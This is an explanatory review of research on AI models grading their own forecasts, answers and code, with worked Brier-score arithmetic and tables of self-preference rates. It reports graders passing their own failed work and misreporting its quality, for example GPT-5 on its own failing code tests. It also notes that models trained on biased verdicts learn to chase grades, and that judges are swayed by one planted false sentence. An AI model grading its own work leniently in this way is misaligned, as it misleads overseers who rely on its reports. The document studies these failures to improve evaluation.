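# When AI systems resolve their own forecasts and claims: how biased is the grading?

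## What it means for an AI system to grade itself

Language models make forecasts, answer questions and carry out tasks such as repairing software. They also increasingly grade that work, and sometimes the same model does both. Suppose someone asks a model in October whether the European Union will publish a certain regulation by 31 December, and the model puts the chance at 80%. In January the same person opens a new conversation with the same model, gives it a web search tool and asks whether the EU published the regulation. The person then uses the answer to grade the October forecast.

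*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions about the last months of 2025. One question was whether the EU would publish, by 31 December, a regulation setting a minimum recycled-plastic content for new vehicle types. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that gave a probability for each question. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up what had happened, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was brought in only for the 131 questions on which they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro alone therefore determined the outcomes used to score its own forecasts on more than 90% of the questions.

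Self-grading is a problem only if a model grades its own work more leniently than an outsider would. Whether it does seems to depend a good deal on the kind of work and the grading method.

### Writer, predictor, resolver

The question writer turns a vague interest, such as whether the EU will do something about plastic in cars, into a question with a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes or no. The predictor gives the probability. The resolver later decides whether the answer was yes or no, or annuls (cancels) the question if nobody can settle it fairly. Below, "predictor" also means a system that produced an answer or a claim, and "grader" means any system that marks work, including a resolver.

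In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model to forecast by rewarding it once the outcomes are known. They define the predictor and the resolver by the information each receives. The predictor gets only material dated up to the moment of the forecast. The resolver, a separate model that the training never changes, gets the later news but not the predictions. This separation is optional, and a developer could give all three roles to one model.

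The question's writer also affects how much room the resolver has for judgment. The recycled-plastic question specified the series of the EU's Official Journal in which the regulation had to appear, which leaves little room. If the question had been whether the EU would "act on" recycled plastic, a resolver in January could have defended either verdict.

The verdict then goes into a formula, usually the Brier score. This is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the EU published the regulation, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it did not, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the resolver's verdict determines whether this forecast does much better or much worse than that. The formula is the same for every forecaster, so any bias in the grading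 has to come from the verdict. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 on the full set, the best of the five set-ups that Bosse and colleagues compared. It was also the newest model there, and its score may well reflect better forecasting.

### What could prove the grader wrong

Detecting bias in a grader requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict, determined by something other than that grader. How hard ground truth is to get depends on what the grader is judging.

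Many answers can be checked against an answer key, which takes no judgement. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses maths problems with numerical solutions, factual multiple-choice questions, and short programs that a computer can run.

A task claim is a system's statement that it has done what someone asked, such as "the bug is fixed". A test suite can serve as the answer key for such claims. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, and then rate the correctness of those patches from 0 to 10. Running the tests showed which patches worked. Tests catch only the errors their author thought to test for. MBPP+, one of the benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues, adds stronger tests to an older set of programming problems.

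A forecast can be checked only against the record of events, which doesn't exist when the forecast is made. Even after the event, the record is scattered across official journals, news sites and databases, and someone has to find the right page and read it against the criteria. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, points out that resolving a forecast is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, because it requires evidence about the past rather than a well-judged probability. A "no" is often difficult to reach because it requires establishing that something did not happen.

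Whoever resolves a forecast partly produces the ground truth. Checking the resolver's work requires someone else to resolve the same questions independently, which takes the labour that the AI resolver was meant to save. That is probably a large part of why researchers have studied self-grading mostly on answers and code.

Many answers can't be checked against an answer key either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the majority vote of five models from different families as their reference for replies to medical questions. They note that such a panel understates self-favouring because the family of the judge being tested has a vote.

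### How a model marks work

In the simplest method, the grader reads one answer and gives it a score. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.

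In a 2023 test on a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when it was also given a reference solution. These figures may not hold for newer models, but the reason for using a reference has not changed.

Matching an answer to a reference matters for forecasts too, because some forecasting questions ask for a name rather than a yes or no. If the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the predictor wrote "the FBI", a program that compares the letters marks the answer wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to recognise that the two are the same. This grader has to see the predictor's answer, so it can favour the predictor more directly than the resolver of a yes-or-no question, which doesn't need to see the prediction.

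The remaining method is the checklist, or rubric, in which the grader marks each criterion on a list as met or not met. A criterion can be mechanical, such as "no commas", or subjective, such as the tone of a medical reply. Pombal and colleagues found some favouritism even when the criteria were small factual checks.

Zheng and colleagues gave two reasons for using a model as a grader. It can mark far more work than people can, and it supplies an explanation with each verdict. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, say that human review of thousands of medical scenarios would be too expensive and slow, and their own study used 13,760 model judgments. Resolving forecasts is also slow for people. In the study by Bosse and colleagues,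 careful human resolution took about 13 minutes a question even with AI help, which would come to about 325 hours for the whole set. Kota cites an AI resolver that costs roughly half a cent per question, which is cheap enough that people will use AI graders whatever their faults.

The verdicts also go into training. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on 5,120 questions that another model had resolved. If a grader's verdicts are biased towards the model in training, the model learns to get high grades instead of getting better at the task.

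### How close the grader is to the author

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses "self" in a purely empirical sense, to mean that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text. The paper does not claim that the model has any notion of itself. This is the sensible reading of "self", but it covers very different situations.

In the closest form of self-grading, the system produces and grades the work in the same conversation. For example, a coding agent writes a patch, and the user's next message asks whether the patch is correct. The agent then grades the patch with the whole exchange in its context, including its own earlier reply containing the patch. Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" to mean rating identical work more favourably when the conversation makes it appear to be the grader's own.

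Their comparison case is a fresh context, a new conversation in which the user's message contains the work but not the exchange that produced it. The model may still be grading its own text, but the layout of the conversation doesn't show that the model wrote it. The January question about the regulation is an example, as long as nobody pastes in the October exchange.

In a looser form of self-grading, the grader and the forecaster are different models, but they come from the same developer or one was trained on the other's outputs. This can happen unplanned in forecasting, because months can pass between forecast and resolution and developers keep replacing their models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of openly available models on general chat prompts, with no model judging its own text. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage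 points more support from judges in that family than from judges in the other families.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour "student" models trained on data written by the judge or a related model. The average score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the data, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. Knowing that two models belong to the same family therefore gives only a rough idea of how much favour to expect.

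### Wrong, lenient, or partial to its own

A grader can be bad in several ways, and the remedies differ. Take some made-up numbers for graders that check software patches.

- An inaccurate grader passes 20 of every 100 broken patches and rejects 20 of every 100 sound ones, whoever wrote them.
- A lenient grader rejects hardly any sound patches but passes 30 of every 100 broken ones, again whoever wrote them.
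- A self-preferring grader passes 30 of every 100 broken patches of its own and only 10 of every 100 equally broken patches from unrelated models.

Pombal and colleagues express the distinction as a ratio. They divide the rate at which a grader wrongly passes its own failures by the average rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. The lenient grader above scores 30/30 = 1, which means no self-preference, and the self-preferring one scores 30/10 = 3. The ratio doesn't show how many failures get through, since a grader that wrongly passes 3 in 100 of its own failures and 1 in 100 of other models' also scores 3. A user whose model grades only its own work sees just the 30 and can't tell whether leniency or self-preference explains it. Using an unrelated grader would remove the self-preference, but if the new grader is just as lenient, as much bad work gets through as before.

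A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which Chen and colleagues call legitimate self-preference. They reserve "harmful" for cases where the grader picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. Here, self-preference means the favour a grader shows its own work beyond what the work's quality and the grader's general leniency explain.

A resolver grading forecasts is lenient towards the predictor if it leans towards whichever side of 50% the forecast was on. A general lean towards yes is different, because it improves the score of an 80% forecast but worsens that of a 20% one. A resolver can be lenient without seeing the forecast if it tends to reach the same conclusions as the predictor, as a copy of the predictor may well do.

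### A short history of the suspicion

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues used "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, for a model's tendency to favour its own answers when grading. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data could not settle whether the effect was real. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked the bias to models' ability to recognise their own text. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the self-preference of strong models was deserved, though not all of it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argued that most of what earlier studies had measured came from graders being unsure on hard questions, where they would often have picked another model's wrong answer too. In *Self- and Other-Labels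 Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models rate sets of story elements. They found no general self-preference in blind grading, after controlling for quality and severity and dropping two judges that barely told the sets apart, but a label reading "your own selection" did raise the scores. However, when Ansari and colleagues tested eight recent models on clinicians' questions, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Those questions had no answer key, so we don't know whose ranking was more accurate. None of these studies asked a model to resolve a forecast.

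## Theory: how a biased verdict arises and how far it moves a score

A grader can pass too many of its own wrong answers without favouring its own work. Without an answer key, the obvious way to check an answer is to work the problem again and compare the results. A model that got the problem wrong the first time will often make the same mistake again, and so pass the wrong answer. A reader made roughly this point in a comment under a forum post by Panickssery and colleagues, and added that it would also hold for two people, or for one person on two occasions.

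### Making the same mistake twice

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A grader then solves each question afresh and passes every answer that matches its own. An independent grader that repeats a given wrong answer 20% of the time passes 8 of the 40 wrong answers. If the model grades itself and repeats its own mistakes 70% of the time, it passes 28. If both graders also pass 54 of the 60 right answers, the independent grader reports an accuracy of 62%, close to the true 60%, and the model grading itself reports 82%.

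The model would pass the same mistakes no matter who made them, but other people's work contains fewer of them. It would still score 70/20 = 3.5 on the ratio Pombal and colleagues use, so this counts as self-preference in the sense used here, even though the model isn't favouring its own work. The cause makes no difference to someone relying on the grades, because the model passed 28 wrong answers either way.

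The remedy does depend on the cause. Removing the author's name or starting a fresh context might stop a grader from being lenient with work it recognises. Neither helps if the model makes the same mistake again when it grades. Catching that mistake requires a grader that errs on different questions, or evidence that the model didn't have when it answered, such as a test run or an official record.

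Some of the clearest evidence for shared errors comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told who wrote them. Every model was more likely to pass its own errors. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of passing a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the grader had produced it. On average, the models passed 71% of their own wrong answers. Combined with those odds ratios, this implies that they passed very roughly 20% to 50% of other models' errors, so the made-up example is among the worse cases in the range the study measured. When the models answered again without seeing the original wrong answer, they made the same error, or one compatible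 with it, 79% of the time.

The argument is weaker where checking is easier than solving. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Checking helped more on logic and maths than on factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. A checker accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own errors. A plausible reason is that the newer reasoning models already check their work as they go (the Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers), so the remaining errors are the ones their own checks missed.

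In practice, graders are not fully independent of the models they grade. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often share mistakes even when different companies built them. They also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. So a grader that answers the questions itself can be too harsh as well as too generous, and a strong predictor graded by a weak resolver may look worse than it is.

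All of these results are about answers, not forecasts. A resolver can look up what happened, so a misjudgement about the future shouldn't carry over to the verdict. Other errors behind the forecast can carry over, such as a misreading of the resolution criteria, a false belief about how an institution works, or trust in an unreliable source. For forecasts with clear criteria, a 70% repeat rate is probably far too high an estimate.

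### What a changed verdict does to the score

Suppose an event did not happen but the resolver records a yes. The Brier score of a forecast p then changes from p² to (1 − p)², and the difference is

(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p.

At p = 0.8 this is −0.60, which improves the forecaster's score. If the resolver makes this mistake on 5% of questions, and each of those forecasts was 80%, the mean score improves by 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03.

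Recording a yes for an event that did not happen worsens the Brier score of a 20% forecast by 0.60, improves that of a 95% forecast by 0.90, and leaves that of a 50% forecast unchanged. Recording a no when the event did happen has the opposite effects. In general, a wrong verdict helps a forecaster only if the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and it helps more if the forecast was confident.

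This limits how much a small error rate can inflate a score. Of 100 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 20 don't happen. For a 5% error rate to work entirely in the forecaster's favor, the resolver has to record a false yes for five of those 20 and make no mistakes on the other 80. Ordinary carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern, but errors the resolver shares with the forecaster might, because they fall where the forecaster was wrong.

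### Two forecasters, one set of verdicts

Resolver errors can affect a ranking even when every forecaster faces the same verdicts, because a false yes changes different forecasts' scores by different amounts. It changes the score of a forecast p by 1 − 2p and that of a forecast q by 1 − 2q, so the first gains 2(p − q) on the second. With forecasts of 80% and 60%, the scores improve by 0.60 and 0.20, and the gap between them moves by 0.40. If that happens on 3.75% of the questions, the gap in mean scores moves by 0.0375 × 0.40 = 0.015.

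In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, which also did most of the resolving, scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, a gap of 0.015. Resolver errors could explain the whole gap only if they were very one-sided. If the two models' forecasts were 20 percentage points apart, the resolver would have to get 3.75% of the questions wrong, always in Gemini's favor. If the forecasts were only 10 points apart, it would take 7.5% of the questions, which is more than the resolver's entire estimated error rate of 4.9%. If they were 50 points apart, 1.5% would be enough. Errors in Gemini's favor may account for some of the gap, but the published scores don't show that they do.

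A false verdict raises the score of any forecaster that made the same mistake as the resolver, even if the two models are unrelated. If the mistake is common, most forecasters' scores rise, and the one forecaster that got the question right drops in the ranking.

### Random errors and aligned errors

The effect of a given error rate depends on which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a resolver gets five verdicts wrong for the same well-calibrated forecaster, who made 100 forecasts of 80%. If the errors are random, about four turn a yes into a no and one turns a no into a yes, because four times as many events happened as didn't. If the errors are aligned with the forecast, all five turn a no into a yes.

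| Verdicts on 100 forecasts of 80% | Recorded yes | Recorded no | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80 | 20 | 0.160 |
| Five random errors | 77 | 23 | 0.178 |
| Five errors towards the forecast | 85 | 15 | 0.130 |

So a 5% error rate can make the forecaster's score look worse by 0.018 or better by 0.030. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the resolver's mistakes helped or hurt the score, so readers also need to know whether those mistakes moved verdicts toward the forecasts or away from them.

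Random errors at a rate e add e(1 − 2p)² to the expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast p. This penalty is zero at 50% and grows towards the extremes. If 5% of verdicts are wrong at random, events with a true probability of 80% get a yes only 77% of the time, so a forecaster can expect a better score by saying 77% than 80%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same incentive under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. In its toy model, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 5% of outcomes flipped, the best simple policy is to keep every forecast between about 9% and 91%. The paper also cites error rates of 1% to 5% for resolution by web search.

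Random errors also make good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart. Two papers reach different conclusions about this effect on a related question, whether models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes this measure as noisy but unbiased when grading errors are unrelated to confidence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) instead derives a systematic shrinkage towards 0.5. If random errors flip a share r of the grades, a true value A becomes A(1 − 2r) + r, so 0.90 becomes 0.82 when r is 10%. The derivation holds when right and wrong answers are about equally common, so "unbiased"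 seems to understate the problem. Both papers treat errors that correlate with the model's confidence as a separate and more serious problem.

If a resolver's errors are purely random, knowing the error rate is enough to correct the scores on average. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) constructs scores from noisy outcomes that, in expectation, rank forecasts as the true outcomes would. This kind of correction fails if the chance of an error depends on the forecast, because no single error rate then describes the resolver.

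Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the new test detects 80% of true cases and the older one detects 50%. If the two tests err independently, the new test still appears to detect 80%, but the comparison overstates its false alarms. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

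### Looking calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 80% happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 100 events and only 65 happen. The model is overconfident, and its true Brier score is 0.25, no better than if it had said 50% every time. If the same model resolves the questions and wrongly records a yes for 15 of the 35 events that did not happen, it appears perfectly calibrated, with 80 of the 100 events recorded as happening and a Brier score of 0.16.

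Fifteen false verdicts in 100 is far more than anyone has reported for a careful resolver. But if the true rate were 77 in 100, three false verdicts would be enough to produce the same result. More data wouldn't expose the problem, because the same resolver judges every new question.

Weather forecasters have long known a version of this problem. They often score a forecast against an "analysis", a gap-free estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short forecast from the same model. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020) show in *"Twin-analysis" verification* that the measured squared error equals the forecast's true squared error, plus the squared error of the analysis, minus twice the covariance of the two errors. The more the forecast and the analysis err in the same direction, the larger the covariance and the better the score, even if the forecast is no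 more accurate. In the extreme case, a system that uses no observations and checks its forecasts against themselves gets a perfect score.

Hotta and colleagues separate two sources of the shared error. The forecast and the analysis may derive from the same starting estimate, or they may come from a model with a standing bias. To remove the first source, they ran the same system twice from independent starts and scored one run's forecasts against the other run's analysis. The scores got significantly worse for lead times of up to about two days, so the ordinary method had been too optimistic. Both runs still had the standing bias, which they call very difficult to tackle. A fresh context is a similarly partial fix for a language model, since the same model still does the grading even without the shared conversation.

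The distortion can also be large enough to affect rankings in weather forecasting. *HealDA* (2026) reports that scoring a machine-learning forecast against its own system's analysis can shift results by about as much as the reported differences between recent systems, and recommends comparing systems against one common outside reference.

### Whether the resolver sees the forecast

If a resolver sees a forecast of "80%" before looking anything up, the number can bias its verdict towards yes. Hiding the forecast from the resolver prevents this. The bias is not self-preference, since a rival's forecast in the same place in the prompt could have the same effect.

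Experiments on other kinds of grading suggest that an earlier verdict can pull a model's judgment toward it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed models an earlier verdict on each item they judged. In a classification task with human-labelled answers, seeing a wrong label changed 10.18% of correct judgments to that label. In a scoring task, a warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its effect.

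Letting a judge look up the facts doesn't reliably protect it from bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to inspect an AI agent's finished work, then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the false sentence. More decisive wording had a larger effect, which suggests that a forecast of 95% would bias a resolver more than one of 60%. But a forecast is a weaker cue than an expert's verdict, because it reports what someone expected before the event, which gives a resolver an obvious reason to set it aside. The effect on forecast resolution is probably smaller, but neither experiment measured it.

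Clinical trials offer a hint about when seeing the forecast would matter. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools studies of what happens when the people assessing patients know who got the treatment. It found almost no effect across objective and subjective outcomes combined, but for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit considerably. A newer review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also found signs of exaggeration, with low to moderate certainty. By analogy, seeing the forecast should matter little when the criteria are as tight as those of the recycled-plastic question, and rather more when they are loose.

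Hiding the forecast from the resolver doesn't correct false beliefs that the resolver shares with the predictor. Suppose a model gave the recycled-plastic regulation an 80% chance in October because it wrongly believed that a political agreement between the EU institutions amounts to publication. In January the same model, in a fresh context and without seeing its forecast, searches the news, finds a report of such an agreement and records a yes. The verdict matches the forecast because both rest on the same false belief, and the model would have recorded a yes whatever probability it had given in October.

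## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If a model prefers its own advice on cleaning a showerhead to another model's, it could be biased or its advice could be better, and there is no known right answer to check against. Collecting more choices like this doesn't help, because a model that prefers its own news summaries 70% of the time may have written the better summary 70% of the time. Researchers often compare a model's choices with people's, but people disagree with each other about chat replies and summaries. A model that likes longer answers than people do will also look biased toward its own answers if it happens to write longer ones.

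Maths problems avoid most of this. If a model answered 14, another model answered 12 and the right answer is 12, the first model's vote for 14 is an error, however well either answer reads. An experimenter can count how often a model votes for its own wrong answers. Deciding what to compare that count with is harder.

### Voting for its own mistakes

Chen and colleagues had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH500 for maths, MMLU for factual knowledge and MBPP+ for code. The answers were not labelled with the names of the models that wrote them. Each model judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

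The informative questions are those where exactly one of the two answers is right. Chen and colleagues took two measures from them. The first is the share of a model's votes for itself where its answer was right. The second, which measures harmful self-preference, is how often the model voted for itself when it was wrong and its opponent was right.

Qwen2.5-72B was the most accurate of the 11 models, and 97% of its votes for itself on the maths problems were deserved. But when it was wrong and its opponent was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on the maths problems and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

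Both can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions, each with exactly one right answer. If it votes for itself on all 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are deserved (96%), yet it backed itself in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If it voted for itself every time, 95% of those votes would still be deserved. A high share of deserved votes therefore mostly shows that the model answers well, and is a poor guide to whether it can spot its own mistakes.

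The same caution applies to their finding that models that answer better also grade better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code, where 1 would be perfect. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a model that always votes for itself will vote correctly more often if it writes more correct answers.

Harmful self-preference also rose with ability, clearly on maths and factual questions but only weakly on code. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues put this down to overconfidence. Another possibility is that strong models get only the hard problems wrong, where any wrong answer can look right.

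### Voting for somebody else's mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the effect to hard questions, so they compare how often a grader votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for other models' wrong answers to the same problems. They apply this "evaluator quality baseline" to Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500.

1. Take the problems that Qwen got wrong and an opponent got right. There were 20.
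2. Show Qwen its own wrong answer beside the opponent's right one, in both orders, and record the probability it gives to voting for its own. The average was 54.1%.
3. Keep the problem and the right answer, but replace Qwen's wrong answer with a wrong answer from some other model. Qwen is now judging two strangers. It gave the wrong answer 34.1% of the vote on average.
4. Subtract. Qwen's own mistakes got 20.0 percentage points more of the vote than other models' mistakes.

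(The 54.1% is lower than the 86% above partly because of how the two studies count. Chen and colleagues record a full vote for the model if it picks itself in one order and declares a tie in the other, while Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities.)

Qwen still shows a bias here, but a much smaller one than step 2 suggested. Most of the other models show none on MATH500. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 21.4% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 25.2%, so if anything it favored its own slightly less.

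Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, meaning that the gap in step 4 was too large to be a plausible fluke for about half of the combinations of model and task. For the rest, the gap was small, absent or negative.

Roytburg and colleagues also report that, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared once they subtracted the votes that other models' wrong answers received, leaving 10.4%. In their conference abstract, the 89.6% appears instead to refer to the findings that stayed significant. Only the first reading fits the paper's conclusion that 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control.

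The average reduction in bias on MATH500 was 98.76%, but this includes a 63% reduction for Qwen2.5-72B and a 118% reduction for Llama-3.3-70B. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model leans against itself, which offsets the remaining bias of models that lean towards themselves. An average near 100% therefore doesn't show that the bias has vanished. For someone who plans to use Qwen2.5-72B as a grader, its own figure of 20 points is more relevant than the average, though it is based on only 20 problems.

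The bias persisted most on the factual questions, where seven of the 11 models still favoured their own wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B, which showed no bias on maths, had the largest bias here, at 23.3 points. The control also changed how the models ranked. On code, Qwen2.5-72B went from third-least biased to most biased. In a rerun of the news-summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less of the vote than they gave other models' weaker summaries. Another AI model judged which summaries were weaker, because summaries have no answer key.

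The control doesn't rule out that the grader is repeating its own mistake, because the stranger's wrong answer in step 3 usually differs from the grader's. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a check using only replacements that ended in the same wrong answer as the grader's. Averaged over maths, facts and code, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5-32B. Repeated mistakes may explain part of the larger model's bias, but both models also seem to favour something in their own working beyond the final answer.

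### Criteria that a program can check

In these experiments the grader had to choose between two answers. In much practical grading, the grader decides only whether a piece of work meets a condition, which is closer to what a resolver does. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models on this kind of grading, using two sets of criteria. One set came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where each criterion was whether the code passed one of 5,685 hidden tests. In both cases a program determined the correct verdict, so it was not a matter of taste.

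Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference, reporting that a grader could be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the work was its own or came from its own model family. The evidence on IFEval is thin. Eleven of the 12 graders were at least slightly more lenient with their own work, but the effect was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B (8% more likely) and Qwen3 235B (30%). GPT-5 was 47% more likely to pass its own failures, but it had only 32 and passed 7, so the difference could easily be chance.

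The code results are much firmer. The table gives the share of failed tests that six of the graders wrongly marked as passed.

| Grader | Its own failed tests | Unrelated models' failed tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
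| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 graded other companies' code very well but its own poorly. Gemma 3 27B showed no favouritism but was still useless as a grader, because it passed half of the failing code. Of the six models, Llama 4 Maverick passed the largest share of its own failing code, although its ratio was only 1.3.

The ratio of 20 also sounds worse than its effect on a score. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and passing 128 of those by mistake would raise its score by about 2.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more tests and wrongly passed 253 of them, which is worth about 4.5 points. (Both figures ignore sound work that the graders wrongly rejected.)

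GPT-5's rare failures are probably subtle, so any grader might miss them. Pombal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times more likely to pass its own failure than the other model's, depending on which model it was compared with. Roytburg and colleagues used a similar control, and here a large bias remains after applying it. The control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test while one bug is harder to see than the other.

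The bias also extended to models from the same developer. gpt-oss-120B was about nine times more likely to pass failing code from GPT-5, which is also an OpenAI model, than failing code from unrelated models. That ratio is higher than the one for its own code, which again may be because GPT-5's bugs are harder to find.

Pombal and colleagues also compared checklists with the two older ways of grading, though only on IFEval and without the commercial models. Choosing between two answers produced clearly more self-preference than a checklist did, probably because the grader's own text appears beside another model's and is easier to recognize. Giving a single overall score produced about as much self-preference as a checklist. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more than asking about all of them together.

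For subjective criteria, the study used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, some of them about matters such as tone. The reference grade was the majority vote of five models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those of unrelated models. Its grading inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to other models' scores. For Gemma 3 4B, the inflation was nearly 11 points. The two Llama models were less likely to pass their own failures than other models'. Self-preference was strongest for criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health, and somewhat stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit.

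Grading can evidently be biased even when the criterion is clear. GPT-5's favouritism was far larger on code tests with a definite answer than on the tone of medical advice. Whether a program passes a test is objective, but a grader that only reads the code has to work out the result, and it can make mistakes in the same places where it wrote the bug.

### Making do without an answer key

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) returned to chat questions and tried to control for quality by pairing equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. On the showerhead question, for example, Claude Sonnet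 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around the showerhead, and their scores differed by 0.125, so their answers counted as equal.

Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 74.1% of its pairs. When it chose between two other models' equally good answers, a given answer won both times in 43.4% of the pairs. The difference of about 31 points is its self-preference.

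| Result | Models (difference in percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Favoured their own answers | LongCat-Flash-Chat (+31), DeepSeek-V3.2 (+23), Gemma 3 12B (+18), Gemma 3 27B (+15), Qwen3 235B Thinking (+12), Grok 3 Mini (+10), GLM-4.5-Air (+10), Qwen3 235B (+9) |
| No significant difference | Grok 4 Fast (+4), DeepSeek-V3-0324 (+2), Llama 3.2 3B (0) |
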